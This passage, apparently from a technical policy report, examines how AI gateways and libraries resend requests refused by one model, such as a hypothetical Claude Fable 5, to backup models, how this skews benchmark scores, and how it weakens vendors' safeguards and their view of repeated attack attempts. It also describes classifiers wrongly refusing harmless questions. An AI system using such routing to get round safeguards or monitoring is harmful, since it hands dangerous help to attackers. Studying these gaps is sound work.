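Zheng doesn't distinguish refusals before any output from refusals partway through an answer. The sample code streams its answers, so a late refusal could leave the user with a partial answer. The notice also doesn't cover written refusals. Vercel can rerun a successful response when, for example, the model's confidence meets a condition set by the caller, but only for what Vercel calls decision requests. On any other type of request, the gateway rejects the condition with a 400 error.

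### A chain that ends at Google

The example in Vercel's fallback documentation goes beyond Claude:

```
model: 'anthropic/claude-fable-5',
providerOptions: {
  gateway: {
    models: ['anthropic/claude-opus-5',
             'google/gemini-3.1-pro-preview']
  }
}
```

This chain uses the answer from the first model that succeeds. The patient's question goes to Fable 5, which refuses it, and then to Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, and if they also decline the question, it goes to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. From then on, Google's safeguards apply.

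Vercel combines this with host failover, which is on by default. For each model, the gateway tries the available hosts and moves to the next model only if they all fail. Vercel can reach Claude through several hosts, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, so on a literal reading the gateway would send a refused question to Bedrock before trying Opus 5. That would be pointless, since Bedrock runs the same classifiers. Zheng's wording suggests that the gateway goes straight to the next model instead.

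A customer can also restrict the hosts with the `only` setting, which the gateway applies to every model in the chain. If `only` lists just Anthropic, Gemini has no permitted host, so the last step of the chain should fail and the refusal should stand. A team-wide list of allowed hosts has the same effect. Vercel offers these settings for controlling where data goes, but they also let a company stop its developers from sending refused requests to other vendors. With these restrictions, the gateway also can't fall back to Gemini during an Anthropic outage.

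It isn't clear who pays for the refused attempt. Vercel said in its announcement that customers pay for the model that completes the request. But Anthropic now charges for biology refusals, and Vercel says that it passes on hosts' prices without a markup.

### What Vercel records about each attempt

Vercel returns a list called `modelAttempts` with the response. It names every model the gateway tried and, under each model, every host, with the status code, the error message and the response time. Vercel's sample, from a different chain, records these attempts:

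| Model | Host | Status | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google Vertex AI | 500 | 15.7 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 500 | 0.3 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 200 | 4.5 seconds |

Unlike OpenRouter's `model` field, this shows why Gemini didn't answer. An operator could also see that one slow failure caused most of the 20-second wait, and set a shorter timeout for that host.

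The sample covers only server errors, though. A refused attempt would have a status of 200, and Vercel doesn't show what the list contains in that case. If the list records only that the attempt failed with a 200, the operator has to infer the refusal. Anthropic's `trigger` field gives the refusal and its category.

The sample also contains a small mistake. Each attempt lists Vercel's standard name for the model and the host's own ID for it, but in the successful attempt the name is Claude Opus 5 and the ID is for Opus 4.8. Someone presumably updated one field and missed the other. An operator who needs to know which model answered should log both.

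### Bedrock leaves the retry to the customer

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that hosts models from several vendors. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* warns that refusal rates are "materially higher than on previous Claude models" and tells customers to handle refusals as "a primary response path", meaning their code should expect them. Bedrock won't retry a refused request on another model for them. Anthropic's server-side fallback doesn't run there, and Anthropic says a request with the fallback header gets a 400 error.

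Bedrock offers the fallback credit on much the same terms as Anthropic's own API. The credit refunds the extra cost of moving a long conversation to another model. According to AWS, Bedrock can return a one-time token with the refusal, and the application sends the token back when it retries the request on another model, such as Opus 4.8.

The customer's application has to notice the refusal, choose the next model and send it the request. If nobody has written that code, the voice assistant gets an empty answer and the patient hears nothing. Anthropic's code library can handle the retry on Bedrock, but the developer still has to install it and list the backup models.

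Bedrock issues no refund token with a refusal if Fable 5 read nothing from the cache, because there is no cost to refund. On Bedrock, Fable 5 caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, so an assistant with short instructions might never receive a refund token. The retry works the same way without the refund token.

To use a token, the customer must choose a "valid fallback target" for the model that refused. For Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the same two that Anthropic permits on its own API. Software can look up this list through Anthropic's API, but Bedrock customers have to copy it from the documentation.

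If the application sends the token to a model that isn't a valid backup, Bedrock returns a 400 error. For every token error, AWS advises resending the request without the token, since the credit is "a cost optimization, not a functional requirement". The rule on valid backups therefore affects only the price. A customer can send the refused question to Sonnet 5, or to another vendor's model on Bedrock, and pay the normal rate. The difference is a tiny fraction of a cent for a one-line question about vaccines, and matters mainly for coding assistants with very long conversations.

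AWS's Fable 5 page says that refusals before any output are free, but its Fable 5.1 page says that whether they are free depends on the refusal category. Anthropic says that its current billing rules, which charge for biology refusals, apply on every platform, so the Fable 5 page is probably out of date.

### Inspect asks Anthropic to make the switch

Inspect is an open-source framework for running AI models through tasks and scoring the results. It was built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer and passes it on for scoring. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refused task then typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed.

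An evaluator can avoid this with the `fallback_models` option, for example by adding `--fallback-models claude-opus-4-8` to the command that starts a test of Fable 5. AISI's example runs `ctf.py`, named for "capture the flag", a type of security exercise on practice systems that a cyber classifier might stop. If it does, Opus 4.8 takes over within the same request.

Inspect passes the list of backups to Anthropic's API and relies on its server-side fallback rather than resending requests itself, so the option works only with that API. On Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Azure, and in batch jobs, Inspect ignores the option and prints a warning. Evaluators can also use only the backups Anthropic permits. AISI's page still lists Opus 4.8 as the only one for Fable 5, although Anthropic has since added Opus 5.

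Two teams can run the same Inspect command on the same model and get different scores because one used Anthropic's API and the other used Bedrock. The Bedrock team's refusals would count as failures, with only a warning in the output to show why. AISI could have written the retry into Inspect, as gateway companies do in their own products, and it would then have worked on any host.

Inspect records each switch. The `model` field of an output names the model that answered, and a `fallback` field gives the model the evaluator requested, the model that took over and the number of requests it served. Inspect adds up these requests for each task, and its log viewer shows the total in a column.

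The count matters for long tasks, where a model may make dozens of calls. After one refusal, Anthropic's sticky routing can send the rest of the conversation straight to the backup model. Inspect records those later calls as fallbacks too, with an empty list of handoffs because no model declined them. An evaluator who counted only refusals could credit Fable 5 with work that Opus did.

Inspect doesn't record why Fable 5 declined if another model then answered. AISI says the API doesn't report the refusal category in that case, though Anthropic's current format does include it. Without the category, Inspect can't identify which refusals Anthropic charges for, and its cost estimates leave out any that came before output. The estimates are therefore too low for biology tests, and a run can exceed the spending limit that the evaluator set.

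Evaluators who don't want to use a second model can set `fail_on_refusal`, which turns a refusal into an error that includes the refusal category. By default, the first such error stops the whole test, so AISI suggests combining `fail_on_refusal` with a setting that lets the other tasks continue.

### Naming a model that Anthropic doesn't permit

Suppose an operator wants Gemini to take over when Fable 5 declines a harmless question. Each platform handles that choice differently:

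| Platform | Who sends the second request | What happens if the backup is Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | The API rejects the whole request |
| Inspect | Anthropic, using the evaluator's list | Anthropic's API should reject it |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer's own code | Gemini can answer if the code calls it at Google, with no credit |
| Vercel AI Gateway | Vercel | Gemini answers |

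Anthropic's list binds only its own API. On Vercel's gateway, an operator can get an answer from another vendor by adding one model name.

On Vercel, the operator picks the next model and may not know why Anthropic permits some backups and not others. A fallback to Gemini doesn't mean the operator is ignoring Anthropic, since they may have added Gemini for outages, and the vaccine question deserved an answer.

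### Benchmark scores "with fallback"

When a classifier declines a benchmark question, the evaluator has to decide which model's answer to count. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the backup and counted the backup's answers. Fable 5 scored 64.9, the highest on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

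The rate varied by subject. It was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but Artificial Analysis found only 2% on GDPval-AA, which tests office-style work.

Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, but some of that score came from Opus 4.8 answering questions that Fable 5 refused. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the whole exam, where it scored a little under 46%, it supplied roughly 4 of the 53 points. Counting refusals as failures would then give Fable 5 about 49%, around 3 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

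*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published scores for Fable 5 both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% without, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 in the score with fallback. The difference is small on Vals AI's overall index, 75.14% against 74.92%, because the index contains few questions that trigger the classifiers.

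A third approach is to drop the tasks where the backup model stepped in. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. Across all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The evaluators also reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, which would put Fable 5's combined score nearer 21%, so the 35% may count something slightly different. This method isolates Fable 5's own work, but it removes most of the science tasks, leaving a different and possibly easier exam.

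Those evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. They had to search the logs to find out which model had done what, a job that Inspect does automatically.

Counting the backup's answers makes sense for an operator who will use the same fallback, because the operator will get the same service. It's misleading for someone who wants to know what Fable 5 can do on its own, or who will call it without a backup. Labeling the score with the fallback helps, but the label is easily lost. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback, 60)" four points above Opus 4.8 on a revised version of its index. By September, it listed the same model as "Claude Fable 5 (max, 62)", where "max" is only the effort setting. The scores differ probably because they come from different versions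 of the index.

Fable 5's average cost with fallback also includes tasks that Opus 4.8 answered. In July, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 "with fallback" at $2.75 per task, compared with $2.03 for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, so the tasks it answered probably lowered the average.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis used Anthropic's `"default"` setting, which sent refused requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The model scored 66, and the backups wrote about 4% of the output. The 4% can't be compared directly with the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks and counted a task in full even if Opus wrote only one short reply.

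The effect on the score was probably small, because Opus 5 scored 63 on its own. But under `"default"`, Anthropic can change the backup at any time, so a later run could give a different score even if Fable 5.1 hadn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by naming the backup.

All of these scores come from fallback between Claude models, so they don't measure how well a chain that ends at Gemini would do. To find out, a Vercel customer would have to run its own questions through the chain and use `modelAttempts` to separate the answers by model.

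## How common these defaults are, and who chooses them

Refusal-triggered fallback can be a default in three ways. A gateway company can switch it on for everyone, but none of the gateways described so far does that. It can leave fallback off but include refusals among the triggers, so that a refusal causes a switch once an operator adds a backup model. Or it can recommend fallback on refusals in its documentation. The eight systems covered so far are too few to judge how common each kind is.

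### Products that act on any error

AI Gateway, a service from the network and security company Cloudflare, moves to the next model on the list if a request "returns an error" or exceeds a timeout set by the developer, according to Cloudflare's *Fallbacks*. The example there sends a question to a Llama model on Cloudflare's servers and, if that fails, to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. *Fallbacks* doesn't mention refusals, but a content-filter error would presumably trigger the fallback too.

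Alibaba Cloud's *AI fallback* presents the feature as protection against a faulty or overloaded model service, but the trigger is "any HTTP 4xx or 5xx error status code", including a 400 from a content filter.

Pydantic AI is a Python library for building agents, programs in which a model works through a task in steps. By default, it falls back to another model after connection failures, timeouts and every 4xx or 5xx response, according to Pydantic's *Models and Providers*. This includes requests the host rejected, because another model may accept them. Classifier refusals don't trigger a fallback by default because they arrive as successful responses, but a developer can add `ContentFilterError` as a trigger. The library then discards any response marked `content_filter`, even one with partial text, and tries the next model. Pydantic warns that this doesn't work for streamed responses.

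One of Pydantic's samples falls back when an answer was filtered, cut off or marked as an error, but its custom rule replaces the default one. A developer who copied the sample would therefore lose fallback for outages. Further down, Pydantic advises keeping the default error type in the list.

Two smaller products take the same broad approach. The VM-X AI gateway has no list of retryable status codes, so any 4xx or 5xx error sends the request to a fallback. Agno's *Fallback Models* describes a Python library with a general fallback list for any error and separate lists for rate limits and overlong prompts. LiteLLM's design is similar but also has a list for content-policy errors. Agno has no such list, so blocked requests presumably go to the general one.

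### Products that leave blocks out

ngrok, a company that connects applications to the internet, takes the opposite view from Pydantic. ngrok's *Handle Gateway Errors* lists rate limits, timeouts, network failures, server errors and rejected keys as reasons to try another model. Any other 4xx response stops the request, because a malformed request "isn't going to succeed on a different provider".

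ngrok and Pydantic interpret an HTTP 400 error differently. ngrok's interpretation is right for a misspelled parameter and Pydantic's is right for the patient's blocked vaccine question, but neither company's default distinguishes between these cases.

Kong, an established maker of gateways for web services, is stricter. According to Kong's *Load balancing with AI Proxy Advanced*, its balancer by default moves to another target only if the connection fails or times out. It returns even a 429 or a 500 to the application unless the operator adds that code to the failover settings. Operators can add 403, 404, 429 and several server errors, but not 400, so they can't make Kong's failover act on an Azure-style block.

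Envoy AI Gateway's *Provider Fallback* lists network errors, 5xx responses and failed health checks as triggers. Similarly, once an operator has ranked models in groups in agentgateway, a single 5xx response can temporarily remove a model from use, and requests move to the next group when every model in the first has been removed.

### Products that let the operator pick the codes

According to TrueFoundry's documentation as of August 2025, the operator of its gateway writes the rules, including which status codes trigger fallback. TrueFoundry advises using recoverable errors such as 429, and treats fallback mainly as a way to reach the same model through another host.

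LangChain has a gateway in private beta. Its *Model fallbacks* also lets the operator choose which status codes trigger a fallback, and suggests 429 and four server errors. One of its example chains starts with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and ends with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the operator added 400, perhaps to catch overlong prompts, blocked requests would also go to Kimi.

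Azure API Management, Microsoft's general-purpose gateway for web services, does nothing about failures until the operator groups several backends in a pool and sets up a circuit breaker, a rule that takes a failing backend out of service. In Microsoft's example, three 5xx responses within an hour trip the breaker for the next hour.

The breaker redirects later traffic but doesn't resend the request that failed. If an operator widened its status-code range to include 400, three blocked questions in an hour could send everyone's requests to the second backend, while the people who asked them still got errors. To resend individual requests, an operator can use Microsoft's *Retry policy*, which has a sample that sends the second attempt to a secondary backend.

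Traefik's *AI Gateway Failover* and Boomi's *Fallback policy* describe gateways that also fall back when they receive status codes the operator has configured. Boomi's example moves requests from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1 on codes from 429 to 504, so a 400 does not trigger the switch.

### The comparison

The table covers the eight systems from earlier sections and eight of the products above. A "yes" for either kind of refusal means that, if the operator lists a backup and keeps the default triggers, the documented rule would send the refused request to the backup. A rule that covers "any error" therefore counts as a yes for content-filter errors, even if the company never mentions refusals.

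| Product | Model fallback on without setup? | Default triggers | Does a content-filter error count? | Does a classifier refusal count? | Who lists the backups? | How can the caller tell which model answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | No | Any error | Yes | Unclear | Operator; application can override | Response headers |
| OpenRouter | No | Overlong prompts, rate limits, downtime, moderation flags | Yes | Yes | Application | `model` field |
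| Portkey | No | Any status outside the 200s | Yes | No | Operator | Unclear; the log shows each attempt |
| Vercel AI Gateway | No | Any error | Yes | Yes | Application | `modelAttempts` list |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | No | Any error | Yes | No | Application or operator | Step number in a header |
| Alibaba Cloud AI Gateway | No | Any 4xx or 5xx | Yes | No | Operator | Unclear |
| Pydantic AI | No | Any 4xx or 5xx, connection failures | Yes | Only if added | Operator | `model_name` field |
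| TrueFoundry | No | Operator's codes | Operator decides | No | Operator | Unclear |
| LangChain LLM Gateway | No | Operator's codes | Operator decides | No | Operator | Unclear; a trace counts the attempts |
| Azure API Management (Microsoft) | No | Operator's rule | Operator decides | No | Operator | Unclear |
| LLM Gateway | No, only host failover | Server errors, timeouts, rate limits, account faults | No | No | Operator | List of attempts |
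| Kong | No | Connection errors, timeouts | No | No | Operator | Header, if switched on |
| ngrok | No | Rejected keys, rate limits, timeouts, network and server errors | No | No | Application or operator | Unclear; a header covers attempts |
| Anthropic's API | No | Classifier refusals | No | Yes | Operator or Anthropic | `model` field, `fallback` block |
| Inspect | No | Classifier refusals | No | Yes | Evaluator, within Anthropic's list | `fallback` field |
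| Amazon Bedrock | No | None | No | No | Customer's own code | The customer's code chose it |

None of the 16 routers and gateways switches models if the operator has configured nothing. Anthropic's consumer apps do, but they aren't gateways. Once the operator has listed a backup model, seven of the 16 resend a request to it by default after a content-filter error, six don't, and three leave the choice to the operator. Four resend by default after a classifier refusal. Nine act on at least one of these two triggers by default, but only OpenRouter and Vercel act on both. None documents written refusals as a default trigger.

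A stricter count would include only the five companies that name refusals or blocks as a trigger: LiteLLM, OpenRouter, Vercel, Anthropic and Inspect. It would exclude Portkey, Cloudflare, Alibaba Cloud and Pydantic AI, whose rules catch blocks only because they catch every error.

Under the looser rule, two of the six smaller products, VM-X AI and Agno, send content-filter errors to a backup. Envoy AI Gateway and agentgateway don't, and Traefik and Boomi leave the choice to the operator. With all six included, nine of 22 products send content-filter errors to a backup by default, and 11 of 22 act on at least one form of refusal. NeuroLink, a library from the payments company Juspay, is too ambiguous to classify. Juspay's *Multi Provider Failover* describes a 400 as "non-retryable", but in a comment in its sample code, "don't retry" means to fail over immediately.

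These counts are rough. The products aren't a random sample, and a private beta is weighted the same as a gateway with thousands of customers. The entries rely mostly on documentation, some of it a year old, and a product's code may treat certain blocks differently from other errors, as LiteLLM's does.

### A recommendation and a trigger are different things

Some companies recommend fallback on refusals without building it in. AWS tells Bedrock customers to expect refusals from Claude Fable 5 and offers them a credit for retrying on another model, but Bedrock doesn't send the second request.

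Some vendors build refusal-triggered fallback into their defaults without recommending it. Cloudflare and Alibaba Cloud discuss reliability and never suggest sending blocked requests elsewhere, but their default rules would do so. OpenRouter counts moderation flags as a fallback trigger and also advises trying an unfiltered model.

Built-in triggers probably matter more in practice than recommendations. A recommendation affects only operators who follow it, while a built-in trigger affects everyone who adds a backup for any reason, including operators who would have declined fallback on refusals if asked.

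### Who decides

The gateway company usually chooses what triggers a fallback, and the operator lists the backup models. In a small company, one developer may do all the operator's work, but in a larger one, the person who lists the backups may never have worked on the application that uses them.

In LangChain's gateway, only someone with permission to manage the organisation can create a fallback configuration, which applications call by name. The `model` field in an application's request only selects one of the configuration's chains. If it doesn't match the alias or first model of any chain, the gateway uses the default chain, so a developer who asks for one model can get another without any failure.

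Cloudflare's *Dynamic routing* similarly lets an application request a named route instead of a model, so a colleague can change the models behind the route without touching the application's code. Cloudflare presents this as suitable for non-technical staff too. LLM Gateway's *Dynamic Routes* describes a comparable editor and a routing record for each request that shows the route's version and the path taken. The team behind the vaccine assistant could therefore test its answers on one model, and someone else could add a second vendor's model months later.

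On other products the application has the most control. A request to Cloudflare's multi-provider endpoint contains the whole list of models, and OpenRouter, Vercel and ngrok accept a list with each request. On LiteLLM, the application's list can replace the operator's.

End users usually can't choose whether a refusal triggers a fallback, though their account can affect it without their knowing. TrueFoundry's fallback rules can apply to a particular user, team or customer, and a Cloudflare route can treat paying users differently from others. If two patients ask the same blocked question, one could get an answer and the other an error. Anthropic's apps are an exception because their users can turn off automatic switching.

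Whether anyone notices a switch depends partly on the product. Cloudflare's `cf-aig-step` response header gives the position of the model that answered, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The application needs its list of models to turn that number into a name, and the header doesn't give the reason the first model failed. Kong's plugin has a setting that puts the selected model's name in a header, according to the configuration reference from Pulumi (2025), which makes tools for managing cloud services.

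Pydantic AI returns more than either. Along with the answer, it lists every failed attempt with the model, the host, the duration and the error message. A developer can use this list to tell content-filter errors from server faults and count them separately. If the developer has set refusals to trigger fallback, a classifier refusal appears in the same list as "rejected" rather than as an error, with the number of tokens it used.

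### How outage protection turns into fallback on refusals

Suppose the team behind the vaccine assistant uses Cloudflare and adds a Claude model as a second step in case Azure goes down. It works as intended during the next Azure outage. Some weeks later, a patient asks, "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" Azure's filter returns a 400 error, so Cloudflare sends the question to Claude. The response header reads `cf-aig-step:1`, as it did during the outage, so a developer who reviewed the headers would probably conclude that Azure had failed again.

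The block was a false positive, so the result is good. But the team never decided to send requests blocked by Azure to Claude, and the setting also sends the ones Azure was right to block.

Alibaba Cloud's "Fallback on backend service errors only" option stops the gateway's own rate limits and blocks from starting a fallback. A block by the host's filter can still start one, because it counts as a backend error. With the option off, a request that the operator's gateway has blocked can go to the backup model, much as a denied request can on Portkey.

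An operator can also turn on refusal fallback unintentionally, because a status code can have more than one meaning. For example, an operator might add 403 to Kong's triggers so that an expired key at one host doesn't stop the application. If the first target is OpenRouter, which now returns 403 for refusals and filter blocks, the same setting would also send refused and blocked requests to the next target. ngrok avoids this by falling back on a 403 only when the host has rejected the key.

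Operators who want protection only from outages can choose a product with narrower triggers or narrow the triggers themselves. Portkey, LangChain and TrueFoundry accept lists of status codes, so operators can leave out 400 and 403. Pydantic AI lets developers specify which kinds of error trigger fallback. The example in its documentation covers rate limits, unavailable services and server errors, but not connection failures or timeouts, which an operator worried about outages would want to add.

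### What is known about live use

No published census of live gateway configurations exists, so it is unknown how many operators list a backup model, how many of those set refusals to trigger it, or how often a refusal leads to a fallback. The available figures cover only related questions.

The best usage data comes from Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on records from more than a thousand customers of the software-monitoring company. More than 70% of the organisations using LLMs use three or more models. Most therefore already have a second model they could name as a backup, though many presumably use different models for different jobs. Datadog notes that its customers invest more in software infrastructure than companies in general.

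Datadog also found that 5% of calls returned an error in February 2026, and 60% of those errors were rate limits. In March, 2% of calls failed, and almost a third of those failures were rate limits. All other errors, including server faults, malformed requests and content-filter errors, affected about 2% of calls in February and 1.4% in March. Blocks returned as errors were therefore at most that share of these customers' calls, and probably much less. These figures are averages, and an assistant that discusses vaccines will trigger filters more often than one that sorts invoices.

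Rate limits are also the failure that most operators want a backup for. If they cause most of an application's errors, a developer who sees the backup answering has good reason to blame a rate limit and could easily miss a few requests that were blocked for their content.

Classifier refusals and written refusals don't appear in Datadog's error rate because both return as successful responses. sm1ck reports in *When the LLM Refuses* that 2% to 8% of model calls were refused or filtered at a chat service with about 300 daily users.

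Figures for gateway adoption are less reliable. TrueFoundry's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI Gateways 2025* (2026) cites a projection by Gartner, a research firm, that 70% of software teams building applications on several models will use AI gateways by 2028, up from 25% in 2025. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. The figures exclude teams that use only one model, and they don't measure fallback use, since a team can run a gateway just to control spending.

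A count of gateways would miss users who get fallback through a library. Datadog found that the share of organisations using an agent framework rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. Datadog counted more than 30 frameworks, including Pydantic AI, so the share relying on Pydantic AI's fallback rule must be well below 18%.

Companies that host their own gateways could supply much of the missing data. OpenRouter, for instance, processes the caller's list of models and the error that started each fallback, so it could report how many requests include a backup and how many switched because of a refusal. LiteLLM would find this harder, because operators can run its software on their own servers and keep the logs.

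## What refusal-triggered fallback does to a vendor's safeguards

Without usage data, nobody can measure how much refusal-triggered fallback weakens safeguards across the industry, but it is possible to work out what happens in one application when a second model takes over refused requests. One view is that fallback repairs the first vendor's mistakes. Another is that it does little harm as long as the second model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The most troubling view is that whichever model on the list refuses least determines which requests are answered.

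### Repairing false positives

The case for fallback starts with the fact that many refusals are mistakes. Anthropic's August update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%, and Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. Most of the biology requests that Fable 5 had been passing to a weaker model were therefore ones that Anthropic later decided Fable 5 could answer. An operator who sent those requests to another model was mostly correcting mistakes. The figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem, because it comes from one unusually strict classifier tested on Anthropic's own traffic.

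A carefully worded request can still be blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Rota's vaccine assistant answers from public-health documents. If it ran on Opus 5.5, a passage about a virus in one of those documents could presumably trigger a refusal even if the patient had only asked when the clinic opens.

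The operator can't adjust the classifier either. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns companies that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of these guardrails "without any real public governance structure". A clinic that has to answer its patients can apply to the vendor for different treatment or, much more quickly, add a backup model.

A gateway resends a refused request whether or not the refusal was a mistake, so it treats the patient's vaccine question the same way as a request that the vendor was right to block. Whether fallback is a good fix depends on what share of the refusals were mistakes and on how well the backup model screens the resent requests.

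### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an application sends 10,000 requests to its first model, which refuses 380 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones. The operator is choosing between two backups for these 400 requests. One has its own safeguards and accepts 95% of the harmless requests and 25% of the harmful ones. The other is unfiltered and accepts all of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones.

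| Backup | Harmless requests answered (of 380) | Harmful requests answered (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Model with its own safeguards | 361 | 5 |
| Unfiltered model | 380 | 19 |

Without a backup model, 380 reasonable requests go unanswered. A safeguarded model from another vendor answers 361 of them. An unfiltered model answers the other 19 as well, but it also gives 14 more harmful answers. OpenRouter's advice to try an unfiltered model after a moderation refusal would therefore gain this operator very little.

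The tradeoff depends heavily on how many of the refused requests are harmful. Suppose half of the 400 are, as might happen in an application that attracts people testing its limits. The safeguarded backup then answers 190 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, while the unfiltered one answers 200 and 190. Choosing the unfiltered model adds 10 answers to harmless requests and 140 to harmful ones.

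Gateway logs don't show which refusals were mistakes, so someone has to read a sample of the refused requests to estimate how many were. Reading a few hundred would take perhaps an afternoon, and an operator could do it before enabling refusal-triggered fallback.

### The most permissive model on the list

If every refusal triggers a fallback, a request stays refused only when every model in the chain refuses it. Adding a model can therefore make the application more permissive but never stricter. The order of the models affects the cost and which one answers, but not whether the user gets an answer. An operator could put the most careful vendor first and still end up with the policy of the least careful one.

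This can happen without an unfiltered model. Suppose the operator in the first version of the example adds a second backup, with safeguards as good as the first backup's, and the two models decide independently. The new model accepts 95% of the 19 harmless requests that are still unanswered and 25% of the 15 harmful ones, which brings the totals answered to about 379 and 9. A third such backup brings them to about 380 and 12, so it answers one more harmless request and about three more harmful ones.

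Assuming that models refuse independently is pessimistic, because vendors probably agree about the most blatant requests. A third model is therefore more likely than average to refuse something that two others have already refused. Even so, each extra backup has fewer harmless requests left to answer and gives the harmful ones another chance.

Fallback may also make strict safeguards more expensive for a vendor. If a vendor refuses a request and a competitor answers it, the vendor loses the sale and the person still gets the answer. Someone at the stricter company could fairly argue that its classifier loses the company money without preventing much. There is no direct evidence that this has led any vendor to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic has reduced its blocking several times since August, but attributes this to more precise classifiers.

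One defence of fallback is that the operator chooses the models on the fallback list and could send every request directly to a permissive one. The stricter vendor's safeguards only ever applied to its own model, so on this view fallback takes away nothing the vendor had a right to control.

Sending refused requests to a backup model is easier to defend when the operator has thought about refusals than when the operator added the backup only for outages. The people using the application didn't choose the backup. A company that picked a cautious vendor for its public chatbot might be surprised to learn that its users can reach another vendor's model by asking something the first model refuses.

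### Whether the backup can do what the vendor feared

The harm depends on what the answering model can do, as well as on how many harmful requests it answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the danger as "uplift", meaning help with causing serious harm that a person couldn't have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine. A backup model that can't provide uplift adds very little danger even if it accepts a dangerous request.

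In the first version of the example, the unfiltered model answers 19 harmful requests and the safeguarded model answers 5. If the unfiltered model is small and old and the safeguarded one is among the strongest available, the 5 answers could do more damage than the 19. This happens if each of the 5 does, on average, more than 3.8 times (19/5) as much harm as each of the 19. Averages can mislead, since one request about a biological weapon could matter more than all the others together.

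Anthropic's fallback relies on this reasoning, and OpenAI has used it too. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors check traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, for suspicious cybersecurity activity and route high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity.

Anthropic also applies the reasoning separately to each subject. Biology questions don't trigger a fallback on Opus 5, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is stronger, so its classifiers stop dual-use biology requests, including some virology questions, and pass them to Opus 5, which can answer them directly.

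Anthropic found in June that weaker and rival models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matched Fable 5 on the tasks in the bypass report that led to the export controls. This supports the capability argument, because resending a request adds little risk if many other models would provide what the first model refused. But it also means that the safeguards cover some tasks that the backup can do just as well. The evidence is limited to one report, and Anthropic had a reason to present the bypass as minor. It also doesn't settle whether Opus 4.8 falls short on the hardest tasks, where the capability gap is supposed to matter.

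The company's proposal for rating the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) uses "capability gain" as its first criterion, meaning how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. An operator could apply the same test to a backup model's answers. Opus 5 provides no gain by explaining that vaccines don't cause autism. But the gain could be large if a rival's strongest model answers a request that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier stopped, and the operator has no practical way to measure it.

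An operator who checks the capability gap between the primary and backup models can't rely on it lasting. A sample in OpenRouter's documentation uses the alias `~openai/gpt-latest`, which presumably points to OpenAI's most recent release. With an alias like this, the backup can become much more capable without any change to the configuration. Using a fixed model name avoids this, but the backup's answers will fall behind those of newer models.

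Some harms require little capability. A small model can write a threatening message about as well as a large one. Anthropic's `general_harms` category covers parts of its usage policy outside the named areas. For requests like these, a weaker backup isn't much safer, so the outcome depends mainly on whether the backup would also refuse.

### What the vendor no longer sees

A vendor can learn more from what a person does after a refusal than from the refused request itself. A patient whose question gets blocked will probably reword it once or twice and then give up, while someone attacking the safeguard may send hundreds of slight variations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to explain why the company keeps prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, since "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." Espionage and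 data extortion are other examples, because each step can look ordinary by itself.

The rule took effect when Fable 5 launched and applies on every cloud that offers these models. It also overrode agreements, negotiated by many regulated companies, under which Anthropic kept no data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough, since sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts.

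Fallback to another vendor interrupts the first vendor's record of a person's attempts. The first vendor still receives the original request and can count how often it refuses a given account. But if the backup answers, the person has no reason to try again, so the first vendor never sees the repeated attempts that would have revealed an attack. In a chat, the gateway typically sends the person's next message to the first model with the whole conversation, including the backup's answer. If the request was a one-off, such as a single step in an automated task, the first vendor sees nothing more.

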